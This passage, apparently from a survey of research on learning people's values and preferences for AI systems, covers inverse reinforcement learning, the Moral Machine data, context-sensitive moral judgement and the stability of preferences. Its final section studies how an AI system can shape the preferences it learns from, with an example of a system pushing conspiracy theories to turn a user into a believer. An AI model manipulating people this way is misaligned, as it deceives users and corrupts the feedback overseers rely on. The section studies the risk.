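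The assumption can be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases. The mother may also call reading the messages a lapse because she is embarrassed. It therefore makes sense to test her answer by making it easy to act on. If she says she wants to stop, the assistant can offer to hide the messages after ten o'clock. Accepting and leaving the setting on would support her account, while refusing would be a reason to ask again.

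### How much damage a wrong model can do

All these remedies leave some error in the assumed link between values and behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a tiny error can matter a great deal. They compared reward functions by how they rank policies, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. If a standard model is slightly wrong about the discount factor (the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it is one step away) or about what each action leads to, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so errors in the discount factor are hard to avoid.

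Even perfectly rational behaviour leaves the reward function partly undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that some additions to the rewards have no effect on behaviour. If the discount factor is 0.9, adding 900 for entering a situation and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later changes nothing, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. An algorithm that assumes 0.9 could therefore include both amounts in the rewards it infers without affecting its predictions. But if the person's true factor is 0.91, the two amounts come to 900 − 910 = −10, which is enough to outweigh a real preference worth 1.

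This is a worst case. A designer could discourage such additions by penalising large rewards, and Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the reward functions the algorithm may consider, although these must include the true one. Some errors are also harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) had already found that assuming the wrong level of random noise does not change the inferred ranking, but this doesn't help with the mother at midnight, whose problem isn't random noise.

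Separating people's values from their mistakes and prejudices matters less when the aim is to predict or imitate behaviour. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. A navigation system can recommend the roads people take without knowing why they take them, but an assistant needs to know why someone has a habit to decide whether to help with it or discourage it.

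### What the Moral Machine found

Prejudice is a further difficulty because a machine could correctly identify it as something a person wants. A landlord who ignores applicants with foreign names may falsely believe that they don't pay their rent. Showing him their payment records would test whether this belief explains his behaviour. If he still ignores them, the preference is real, but that is no reason for a letting system to adopt it.

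The largest collection of such preferences comes from *The Moral Machine experiment*, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published in 2018. Their website showed visitors a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone, and asked whether it should stay on course or swerve. The scenarios varied nine things: whether sparing a group required the car to swerve, and whether its members were people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or less fit, of high or low social status, and crossing legally or not. The site collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

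Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. Visitors also tended to spare women over men and high-status people, such as executives, over low-status people, such as the homeless. Overall, they spared dogs slightly more often than criminals.

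These preferences varied between countries. The preference for high status was stronger where incomes were more unequal, and the preferences for youth and for status were both much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The visitors were volunteers, mostly young, male and college-educated, so even 40 million decisions don't show what humanity as a whole prefers.

The design also required visitors to choose between the two sides. Someone who thinks an executive and a homeless man have equal claims could not say so, and any slight leaning would count as a preference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat the two sides equally. Most then wanted cars to ignore sex, age and status. This is strong evidence that the original answers about these traits did not reflect considered values, though people could have chosen equality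 partly to look good.

There is a better case for following the preference about age than for following the others. People may favour the young because they have more years to lose, as many participants in the kidney interviews did. But then a model should use expected years of life instead of age, which would treat a healthy seventy-year-old differently from a dying one. A reason of this kind is harder to find for sparing women, and harder still for sparing executives. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing between victims by personal features such as age or sex.

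### Whether to filter what the system learns

If designers leave these preferences in, the system will discriminate more consistently than people do. One driver might favour an executive and another might not, but a fleet running the same software would disadvantage the homeless man every time. He would have had no say in the rule, and the people who made it would probably never be in his position. The question is not only hypothetical, because researchers have since built voting models on the Moral Machine data.

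If designers remove the preferences, they replace the public's morality with their own. A company in California might treat deference to the elderly as prejudice, while many families elsewhere regard it as a duty. A designer who keeps only the answers they like is no longer learning values from anyone, and the survey only makes their own opinions seem more authoritative.

The second objection is serious, but it isn't a reason to leave every preference in, because the designers of an unfiltered system have also made moral choices by deciding whom to ask, what to vary and whether people could answer "treat them equally". Designers can at least publish a filter, and others can dispute it. The case for filtering is strongest where the law already forbids the distinction, or where the preference disappears once people can choose equality, as it does for social status. Age is more contested, so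 designers should ask people for their reasons before deciding whether to filter it out. They could also filter preferences by asking whether people endorse them on reflection.

Deleting a feature from the data may not remove the prejudice. Suppose people give status a weight of 1 and don't care about briefcases, but 80% of high-status characters carry one and only 20% of the others do. If the two groups are the same size, a character with a briefcase has an 80% chance of being high-status, and one without has a 20% chance. If the designer deletes status and fits the model again, the model will give briefcases a weight of roughly 0.6. A better method is to keep status in while fitting the model, so that its weight captures the prejudice, and then set that weight to zero when the system makes decisions. This requires the designer to record status even though the system must ignore it.

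## Modelling how context changes a moral judgement

Even a fair weight can be right in one situation and wrong in another. The mother thinks the assistant should keep her daughter's confidences, but would want it to break one immediately if the girl had taken an overdose. Her views are consistent because the facts of the two cases differ. If a model's description of the cases leaves out the danger, it will learn an intermediate weight for keeping confidences, which is too low in the ordinary case and too high after an overdose.

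### Context that gives a reason and context that only sways

An emergency gives the assistant a reason to speak, and a promise gives it a reason to stay silent. Other parts of the context, such as the order of the questions or the choice of words, can change people's answers without giving them a reason to change. One way to tell the difference is to show the person what changed their answer. If the mother learns that she answered differently because her daughter was in danger, she will probably stand by both answers. If she learns that one question said "secret" and the other said "private matter", she will probably want to reconsider.

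In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration that wording can sway people. They described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group saw the same options described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% chose the certain option. In 2014 the Many Labs replication project reported the same effect, at about half its original size, among more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples.

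A model trained only on answers to the first wording would predict that people prefer certainty when lives are at stake, and one trained only on answers to the second would predict the opposite. Designers can guard against this by varying the wording and order at random and averaging the answers. Here, an average of 47% chose the certain option. That shouldn't count as a slight preference for the gamble, because the wording changed the result by 50 percentage points.

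Wording can also carry information. Some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, so for them the two questions describe different facts. A designer should therefore check how people understood the words before treating the influence of wording as irrelevant.

### When people accept queue-jumping

Two of the researchers behind the Moral Machine and other colleagues later studied an everyday rule, that people should wait their turn. In 2020 they recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined standing in a queue at a deli, outside a single bathroom or at airport security. There were 25 cases, and in each one somebody wanted to go straight to the front, such as a deli customer who wanted to ask the cashier for a new spoon. Participants said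 whether this was OK.

They also estimated how much better or worse off jumping the queue would leave the queue-jumper, the person at the front, in the middle and at the end of the queue, and everyone together. Two more questions were about how likely such a case was and what would happen if people could always jump the queue for this reason.

Approval of queue-jumping varied by degrees from case to case. If participants had simply applied a rule, nearly everyone would have agreed on whether each case was acceptable. A more refined rule, that people may jump the queue only if they don't want the main thing it is for, didn't explain the pattern either. Approval most closely tracked the estimate of what would happen if everyone could do the same. How much the queue-jumper stood to gain made almost no difference.

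The researchers represented this with an extended preference network. An ordinary preference network stores conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. The extended version has three layers. The first describes the situation, including where the queue is and why the person wants to jump it. The second holds estimates of the consequences, and the third holds the verdict. A direct link from the location to the verdict represents a quick rule, since participants treated the airport differently from the deli and the bathroom. Links that pass through the estimates represent slower thinking about whether to make an exception.

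To predict a participant's verdict, the simpler version of the network takes each of their estimates, except that of the queue-jumper's gain, and looks up how most people with a similar estimate judged the same case. This gives six votes. When the case is someone asking for a spoon, the network predicts approval if at least four votes are for approval. If the votes split three to three, it predicts the more common verdict at that location.

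The network predicted verdicts slightly better than XGBoost, a strong standard method that combines many small decision trees, and much better than a single support vector machine, which looks for one boundary between the approved and rejected cases. The researchers ran both of these methods on default settings, so the narrow lead over XGBoost is weak evidence that the network predicts better. The network's main advantage is that a person can see which estimates led to a verdict.

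It is less clear that people reason the way the network does. Someone who has already decided that jumping the queue is wrong may exaggerate the harm. The researchers asked half the participants for their estimates first and the other half for their verdicts first, and found no significant difference in any of the 25 cases. But only about 50 people saw each case in each order, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

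### Learning contexts from the spread of judgements

In the queue study, the researchers chose in advance which parts of the situation to record. Delphi, an earlier system from 2021, was a neural network trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements. It returned a verdict on whatever a user described, but it had no list of contexts that anyone could inspect. ClarifyDelphi, a 2023 follow-up, learned to ask a clarifying question before giving a verdict.

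Morlat, Chartouny and colleagues (2025), in *Morality Is Contextual*, tried to discover the contexts from people's judgements and then describe them in plain words. Their system, COMETH, works in five steps:

1. **Write variations on an action.** The researchers chose six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. They used GPT-4 and rewriting by hand to produce 50 scenarios for each, or 300 in total.
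2. **Collect judgements.** They divided 101 people into six groups, and each group judged 50 scenarios by choosing blame, neutral or support. About 17 people therefore judged each scenario.
3. **Identify the action.** A language model reduces each scenario to a short phrase, such as "performs euthanasia". A second program groups phrases with similar meanings, so a scenario about injecting lethal drugs should join the others about euthanasia.
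4. **Group the scenarios into contexts.** For each action, COMETH compares the spread of blame, neutral and support for a new scenario with the spread in each context formed so far. The scenario joins the closest context if the difference is below a threshold, and otherwise starts a new one. COMETH also merges contexts that have become nearly identical.
5. **Describe the contexts.** A language model proposes five short factual features for each context, such as "consent expressed by the victim", and checks which scenarios have them. COMETH then learns how much each feature should count when it assigns a scenario to a context.

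In the fourth step, COMETH measures the difference between the new scenario's proportions, *p*, and a context's proportions, *q*, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where the sum covers blame, neutral and support, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 70% of people blame the person in a new scenario, 20% are neutral and 10% support them. In one existing context, the proportions are 60%, 25% and 15%. The divergence is

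0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15) = 0.108 − 0.045 − 0.041 ≈ 0.02.

The threshold is 0.12, so the scenario joins this context. In another context, the proportions are 20%, 30% and 50%. The divergence from that context is 0.877 − 0.081 − 0.161 ≈ 0.63, far above the threshold.

The researchers set the threshold using artificial samples of 1,000 judgements, where chance makes little difference, but it matters a good deal with only 17. Even if a scenario belongs to a context whose proportions are known exactly, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that 17 people's answers will differ from those proportions by more than 0.12. Some of the contexts could therefore be the result of which people happened to answer.

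Scenarios with similar verdicts may also have little else in common. Most people might support both a mother who steals bread for a hungry child and a man who steals back his own bicycle, but for different reasons. COMETH would put the two in one context and look for features they share. An even split between blame and support is ambiguous too, because it could mean that the case is hard or that two groups disagree about it.

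COMETH predicts the judgement of a scenario by using the scenario's features to find the most likely context, then giving the most common verdict for that context. Averaged over the three language models that Morlat and colleagues used, this matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the researchers simply asked the same models for a verdict.

That gap overstates COMETH's advantage. The models it was compared with did no better on average than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three possible answers. Two of the models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the third had 80 billion. Llama, the 8-billion-parameter model, scored from 41% to 64% depending on the prompt, so a good prompt could bring it level with COMETH's average. COMETH had also learned from the survey, while the researchers gave the models no examples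 of the survey's answers.

The target is a majority label, so it also omits how much people disagreed. A scenario that nine people blame and eight support gets the same label as one that all 17 blame, although a confident prediction of blame is much more useful in the second case. Morlat and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty estimates would reflect moral ambiguity better than a single majority label.

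COMETH's readable features are more promising than its accuracy. For euthanasia, scenarios that mention explicit consent tend to fall into a context where most people support the act. A reader who sees this can ask whether consent is a good reason or stands in for something else, such as the patient being an adult, which would be hard to do with the verdict alone.

### How people and language models respond to the same change

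*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tests whether language models respond to context as people do. Sauter and Schirmer built a dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, from 302 dilemmas in which one of the two options breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers then changed each dilemma in up to three ways, one at a time, keeping the two options the same.

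| Change | What it adds to the hostage case | Rise in the share of people who chose to break the rule, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 8.3 (4 to 13) |
| Emotion | The hostages' terrified screams on a recording | 10.5 (4 to 18) |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 12.2 (5 to 19) |

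The figures for people come from 132 participants and 20 of the dilemmas. Each participant saw only one version of a dilemma, so nobody could compare versions and try to be consistent.

Sauter and Schirmer also tested 22 language models. They asked about each version 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options, to average out the effect of wording. Nearly all the models became more likely to favour breaking the rule, most of them by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average the models responded most to consequences, then to emotion, and least to relationships, the reverse of the order for people.

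The human order is weak evidence, because the three intervals overlap almost completely. The survey also told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family ties over calculating consequences. Most participants were young and European. There is firmer evidence that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without responding to changes in context as they do. GPT-4o-mini matched the human verdict on 65% of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes on only 35%, but OpenHermes was at least as good at identifying the dilemmas in which consequences or emotion most changed people's judgements.

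The experiment doesn't show which of these shifts a system should copy. Further deaths are clearly a reason to act. The screams may add nothing, since anyone could have guessed that the hostages were terrified, or they may make people take seriously a fear they had overlooked. Philosophers disagree about whether it is right to break a rule for one's family but not for strangers. The father might break the rule for his family without hesitation and still want judges and hospitals to treat everyone alike.

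Designers may soon have to settle such questions deliberately, because Sauter and Schirmer found a way to adjust how strongly a model responds to a change in context. They recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B as it read each dilemma with and without the change, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to the model's activity strengthened its response to the change, and subtracting it made the response disappear or reverse. Performance on general tests fell by only one to three percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity to context and a personal assistant more.

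### Noticing what matters

All these methods start from a description that somebody has already prepared. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) explains that writers of test cases pick out much of what is morally relevant in advance. They leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, choose verbs like "steal" and "lie" that show what is at stake, and finish with an explicit dilemma. Readers reasonably assume that whatever remains is important. A system can therefore do well on such cases without having to work out for itself which details matter.

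Nobody prepares the family's record in this way. It contains thousands of music requests, shopping lists and messages about lifts. It also includes the daughter's absences on Thursdays, and perhaps that she stopped mentioning a particular friend in the week the absences began. If the assistant doesn't pick out the detail about the friend, no later calculation can give it any weight.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests this skill directly by asking models to list the morally relevant features of a story. In one story, a nurse called Anika wants her family to pay an agency to care for elderly relatives, instead of sharing out the work through a family ritual. Her father thinks the ritual binds the family together, but she feels it pushes the same women into unpaid work. A second version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and a spoon tapping a glass.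 For both versions, a good list would include the unpaid work and leave out details like the clock.

The second version also adds a soft sigh from Anika's mother, which counts as irrelevant in the test. But the mother may be one of the women who do the unpaid work, and her sigh could show what she thinks. A system that learned to ignore all such details would pass the test but might miss something important at home.

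### Rewording tests

To test whether irrelevant details affect a model's verdicts, a designer can change only those details and count how often the verdict changes. The designer also needs to know how often the verdict changes when the model judges the same unchanged case again.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 preserved the central conflict. Four other models, all now fairly old, then judged who was at fault.

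| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different location or an extra irrelevant sentence | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to persuade, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 10.8% |
| A different point of view, such as telling the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| The same post, but with the explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The same post, with no instruction to choose a verdict | 55.0% |

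The models gave mixed verdicts on an average of 8.3% of the original posts when the researchers ran each post three times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore consider the effect of small edits to be within the models' normal inconsistency. This may understate the effect, because a model is more likely to give mixed verdicts across three runs than to depart from the majority verdict in a single new run. The effect of the edits should therefore be compared with a figure below 8.3%. GPT-4.1 gave mixed verdicts on only 3.9% of the original posts but changed 7.3% of its verdicts after small edits.

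The effect of point of view is too large to dismiss in this way, though its cause is less certain. The rewrites also removed the forum's own vocabulary, and a model may draw different conclusions about someone who tells their own story than about someone described by others, as a careful human reader might. The change caused by asking for an explanation first is harder to justify, because the post stayed the same.

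Sentences meant to persuade sometimes had the opposite effect. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with a claim that he had done nothing wrong, three models blamed him. His certainty might be slight evidence of how he had spoken to her, but it seems a weak reason to reverse the verdict.

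The same idea works with other irrelevant material. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) places unrelated text before a moral question. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) searches 14 models for components that affect their moral answers. It presents each phrase, such as one about stealing medicine for a dying child, with and without the word "morally". A component that responds only when the word is present probably detects the word rather than the moral content.

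A model that never changes its verdict would pass all these tests, so designers also need to add a fact that ought to matter, such as the overdose, and see whether the verdict changes. Sauter and Schirmer change relevant facts in their dilemmas but, as they point out, make no irrelevant changes for comparison. The changes in the forum posts are mostly irrelevant. Tests of the family's assistant should include both kinds of change, and the mother and father should decide beforehand which ones ought to matter. Repeating a few questions on another day would also help, because an answer that varies from week to week can be mistaken for an effect of context.

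### Cases that resemble nothing in the record

While learning, COMETH can create a new context if a scenario's judgements fit none of the existing ones. When it predicts judgements for a new scenario, it has none to compare, so it must choose among the existing contexts. It scores how well the scenario's features fit each context, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two contexts, scores of −2 and −4 produce probabilities of 88% and 12%. Scores of −20 and −22 produce the same probabilities, even though the scenario fits both contexts much worse.

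A simple safeguard is to keep the original scores. If familiar scenarios usually score above −6 for their best context, the system should withhold a verdict on a scenario that scores −20 and consult someone. Morlat and colleagues propose asking people about cases where the system is uncertain or people are likely to disagree, but COMETH doesn't yet do this.

The safeguard fails when nobody thought to record the important difference between two cases. Suppose the daughter asks the assistant to keep another secret. As before, she is calm, nobody is hurt and she says she will tell her parents soon. But this time, an adult she met online suggested keeping it secret. If the record didn't include whose idea the secrecy was, this case would look just like the one about the birthday presents and score very well.

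Designers can estimate how well a model handles new situations by holding back a whole context for testing instead of a random selection of cases. In the queue study, this would mean training the network on the deli and the bathroom and testing it on the airport. The network as built couldn't be tested this way, because it looks up earlier answers for the same location and the same reason for jumping the queue.

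People do better than this. They judge unfamiliar queue-jumping cases fairly consistently, which suggests that they work out exceptions instead of remembering a list of them. An assistant could try something similar by asking, in each new case, who would be worse off, by how much, and what would happen if every assistant did the same. Teenagers would soon stop confiding in assistants if every assistant reported every missed class. But if every assistant kept quiet about adults who ask children for secrecy, those adults would have a safe way to reach children.

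## Telling a change of mind from noise

In October the mother tells the assistant to keep quiet if her daughter confides that she has missed a class. In January the assistant asks her about the same case, and she says she would want to know. She may have changed her mind, she may have been distracted on one of the two days, or she may find the question so close that she could answer either way on any day. The assistant should respond differently to each of these, but its record of her answers would be the same in all three cases.

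### How often people contradict themselves

Surveys of moral preferences for AI usually ask each question once, so they can't detect whether a person would answer differently another time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and included the same six pairs in every session. They analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. On pairs that divided the participants, they gave the other answer 10–15% of the time. Only five of the 52 answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

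In the larger study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair, so haste doesn't seem to explain these answers. They departed from their usual choice most often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. They may have found these cases hard, or they may not have minded who got the kidney.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study by much the same team, analysed 404 people who had passed attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order each time. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the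 other. The other four were evenly balanced. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often on the balanced ones.

### Response stability and the accuracy ceiling

Response stability measures how often someone gives their usual answer to a repeated question:

response stability = times the person gave their more frequent answer / times they saw the question.

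It ranges from 0.5 to 1. Someone who picks patient A in eight of ten showings has a stability of 0.8.

Suppose each of this person's answers is an independent draw with an 80% chance of A. Two answers differ if the first is A and the second B, or the reverse, which happens 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Always predicting A is right 80% of the time, and no fixed prediction can do better in the long run, however sophisticated the model behind it.

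An accuracy score therefore means little without the ceiling. The weights in the heart-transplant study predicted 76% of people's answers, which is close to the best possible if those people would have given their usual answers 80% of the time, but far from it if they would have done so 98% of the time. Agreement between two rounds of answers is a useful benchmark, but it is lower than the ceiling. The person in the example repeats an earlier answer only 68% of the time, so a model that scores 75% predicts their next answer better than their last answer does.

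The ceiling also varies between questions and is lowest for close calls. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these questions reveal the most about where a person draws the line. Active learning often seeks them out, so it may collect the answers people are least likely to repeat.

All this assumes that the variation is noise. If the person chose B twice and then A eight times, a system that noticed the switch could predict every later answer. Response stability ignores order, so it is 0.8 whether the two Bs come first or are scattered among the As. If two Bs were placed at random among ten answers, they would be the first two only once in 45 times, so in one person this pattern is fairly good evidence of a change of mind. But among hundreds of people, a few would show it by chance.

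Response stability also makes people look steadier when they have seen a question only a few times. Someone who answered by coin flip at all six showings would score 0.66 on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

### Model stability

A person's answers to repeated questions may stay the same while their way of deciding changes, or the reverse. To measure this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choice in 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

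model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons, and chance would produce 50%, model stability is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Even a perfectly consistent person would probably score below 1, because 60 answers don't determine the weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed fixed rules without error. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on about 89% of comparisons, compared with 80% for the real participants in their larger study. The fitting could therefore account for more than half of the real participants' disagreement between sessions, although real people's rules may be easier or harder to fit than the simulated ones.

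Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of −0.12 between model stability and the time between two sessions. They call this positive in one place, but the minus sign means that stability falls as the gap grows. Elapsed time accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how people rank on stability. If most people had been steadily changing their views, sessions a week apart should have differed much more than sessions two days apart.

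### Four groups and what might explain them

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

| | More stable models | Less stable models |
|---|---|---|
| **More stable answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Less stable answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

The two groups with more stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, and gave more weight to the feature that mattered most to them. The people whose models were also stable had started with the simplest approach.

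The 55 people with less stable answers but more stable models used many features in every session and weighted them similarly each time. They may have had a settled method that often produced close calls.

The remaining 153 participants also used many features, but the weights in their fitted models changed a lot between sessions. They answered faster than the 55. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have treated each case afresh, or answered partly at random.

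If someone answers partly at random, the weights fitted to 60 of their answers will vary even if their values stay the same. The researchers also measured change by adding up the shifts in weights from one session to the next. That total can only rise, so its strong correlation with session number (0.74) is expected.

A similar problem could affect their finding that people were less stable on comparisons they found difficult. They counted a comparison as difficult if the person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. But inconsistent people tend to have small fitted weights, which make every comparison look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found the link between difficulty and instability, so it is probably real.

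### The effect on prediction

Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices they had held back. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group less stable on both measures than for the group more stable on both. A GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's choices together had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors in every group.

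To see whether predictions got worse with time, they trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable group, the error rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, and narrowly missed statistical significance in the fourth. The rise was small, with each doubling of the number of questions adding less than one percentage point after training on the first session. Most of the gap between the groups was there from the start, which suggests noise more than a gradual change of view.

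Such changes had little time to happen, since even people who completed all five sessions took only about eight days. The participants were lay people judging hypothetical patients, and the study gave them no reason to reconsider, such as meeting someone on dialysis. Doctors and patients might be more or less consistent. About two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, and the people who stayed may have been unusually careful. The results are therefore better evidence about noise, and about how people settle into a way of answering, than about how a mother's views might change over a year.

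### Earlier, later, averaged or neither

When a person's answers conflict, a system has to follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two, or neither. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on why the answers changed.

If the mother learned in November that a friend's son had been missing classes because of bullying, the assistant should follow her January answer. If she gave that answer at the end of an exhausting day, her October answer may be the better guide. Averaging makes sense when both answers are noisy signs of one settled view. With only one answer each way, though, it leaves the assistant at 50%. If she has no settled view, the assistant should ask her again or leave the decision to her when the case arises.

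The participants who came to use fewer features may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their early answers took more into account. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. Their choices could look exactly the same either way, so a later answer is not necessarily closer to a person's considered values.

### Giving recent answers more weight

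If people's views really change, a system can give old answers less weight. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) multiply each answer's influence on training by a discount factor once for every time step since it was given. With a factor of 0.95, an answer 50 steps old has about 8% of the influence of a new one.

They tested this on language models by labelling older examples with one reward model and newer ones with another. Ordinary training treated the change as noise and mostly learned the old preferences, because most of the examples came from before the change. When the change came late and affected most of the labels, the discounted method was up to 20% more accurate. In a separate test using survey opinions that changed gradually, adding the date to each example made no meaningful difference. The data did not include any real person's change of mind.

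The discounted method also matched ordinary training when nothing changed, but it had 10,000 examples over 100 steps, so a factor of 0.95 still left the equivalent of about 2,000 recent ones. A family's record is much smaller. Suppose the mother has always leaned towards silence and gives that answer 80% of the time. A system that goes by the majority of her last three answers will get her usual view wrong about 10% of the time. If it uses her last ten and breaks ties at random, it will be wrong about 2% of the time. An assistant that mistakes noise for a change of mind, and so drops her older answers, is therefore more likely to act on a passing mood.

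### Allowing for mistaken answers

If people are sometimes inattentive, a system can instead correct for errors. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that each person has a fixed true preference and that a known share, *ε*, of the recorded answers are reversed. They weight each recorded answer by (1 − *ε*)/(1 − 2*ε*) and its opposite by −*ε*/(1 − 2*ε*).

With *ε* = 0.2, these weights are 4/3 and −1/3. If A is the true answer, the record contains A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The average weight on A is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1, and the average weight on B is 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0, so the errors cancel out on average. However, the method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*ε*)² times as much data, which is 2.8 times as much when 20% of answers are wrong and 25 times when 40% are.

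Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training a language model to write positive film reviews after reversing 40% of the preferences in the training data. Ordinary training produced an average score of 0.88, while their method scored 0.99, the same as training on clean data. The artificial errors were exactly the kind the method assumes, but real people waver mainly on close calls, so a single error rate won't fit all their answers. Designers also have to estimate that rate.

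This method also treats a real change of mind as error. Suppose the mother answers the same question ten times over several months, saying "keep quiet" eight times and then "tell me" twice. Three ways of fitting her answers give very different results.

| Method | Estimated chance that she wants to be told | When this is right | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all answers equally | 20% | She has always leaned towards silence without being sure | The system is slow to notice a real change |
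| Count each answer half as much as the next one | 75% | She has probably changed her mind | Two distracted evenings outweigh eight careful answers |
| Assume that 20% of answers are errors | 0% | The last two answers were slips | The system ignores a real change, or treats a hesitant view as certain |

Even the choice of discount matters. If each answer counts 90% as much as the next one, the estimate falls from 75% to 29%.

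### Asking for reasons

When the cause is unknown, a designer can first find out how much of the variation is noise by repeating a few questions within the same week and again some months later. If the mother's answers differ 10% of the time within a week and 40% of the time over several months, the noise seen within a week can't explain most of the longer-term difference. But the comparison can't show whether her answers changed because she learned something or because she is anxious this winter.

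The assistant has to ask the mother why her answers differ. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't reveal why people change, even when researchers follow them over time, and that systems need to collect reasons as well. The assistant could show her both answers and ask what is different now. If she mentions the bullied boy, it can give more weight to the January answer. If she says she wasn't paying attention when she gave one of them, it can discard that answer. If she still can't decide, it should record that she is unsure instead of forcing a preference.

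Her explanation may be wrong too. At the end of the five sessions, Keswani and colleagues asked participants how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the most stable answers had the largest gap between the importance they reported and the importance inferred from their choices, probably because they named more features than they used. If the mother's January answer was only a slip, asking her to justify it may lead her to invent a principle, which the assistant would then apply to other cases. So it makes sense to ask only when the two answers would lead the assistant to act differently, and to make "I don't know" an easy reply. Frequent questions could also change her views, since an assistant that keeps bringing up missed classes may make her worry more about them.

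## Keeping the system from shaping the preferences it learns

If the assistant's questions do make the mother worry more about missed classes, she opens its alerts faster and asks for more detail, and the assistant records both as evidence that she wants these alerts. After its next update it sends more of them. People adapt to the system, and it then learns what they want from their adapted behaviour. After a year the model may predict the mother's behaviour very well, partly because the assistant has helped shape that behaviour. Her answers would also have varied anyway, so we can't tell from the record alone how much of the change the assistant caused.

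### When the reward function can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally modelled this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. Their model adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person rates the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

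In their main example, a system chooses what to show a man called Bob. At each step it can push conspiracy theories at him or leave him alone. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, so he scores the first push at −100. But the push turns him into a believer, and he scores every later one at +100. If the system leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original view.

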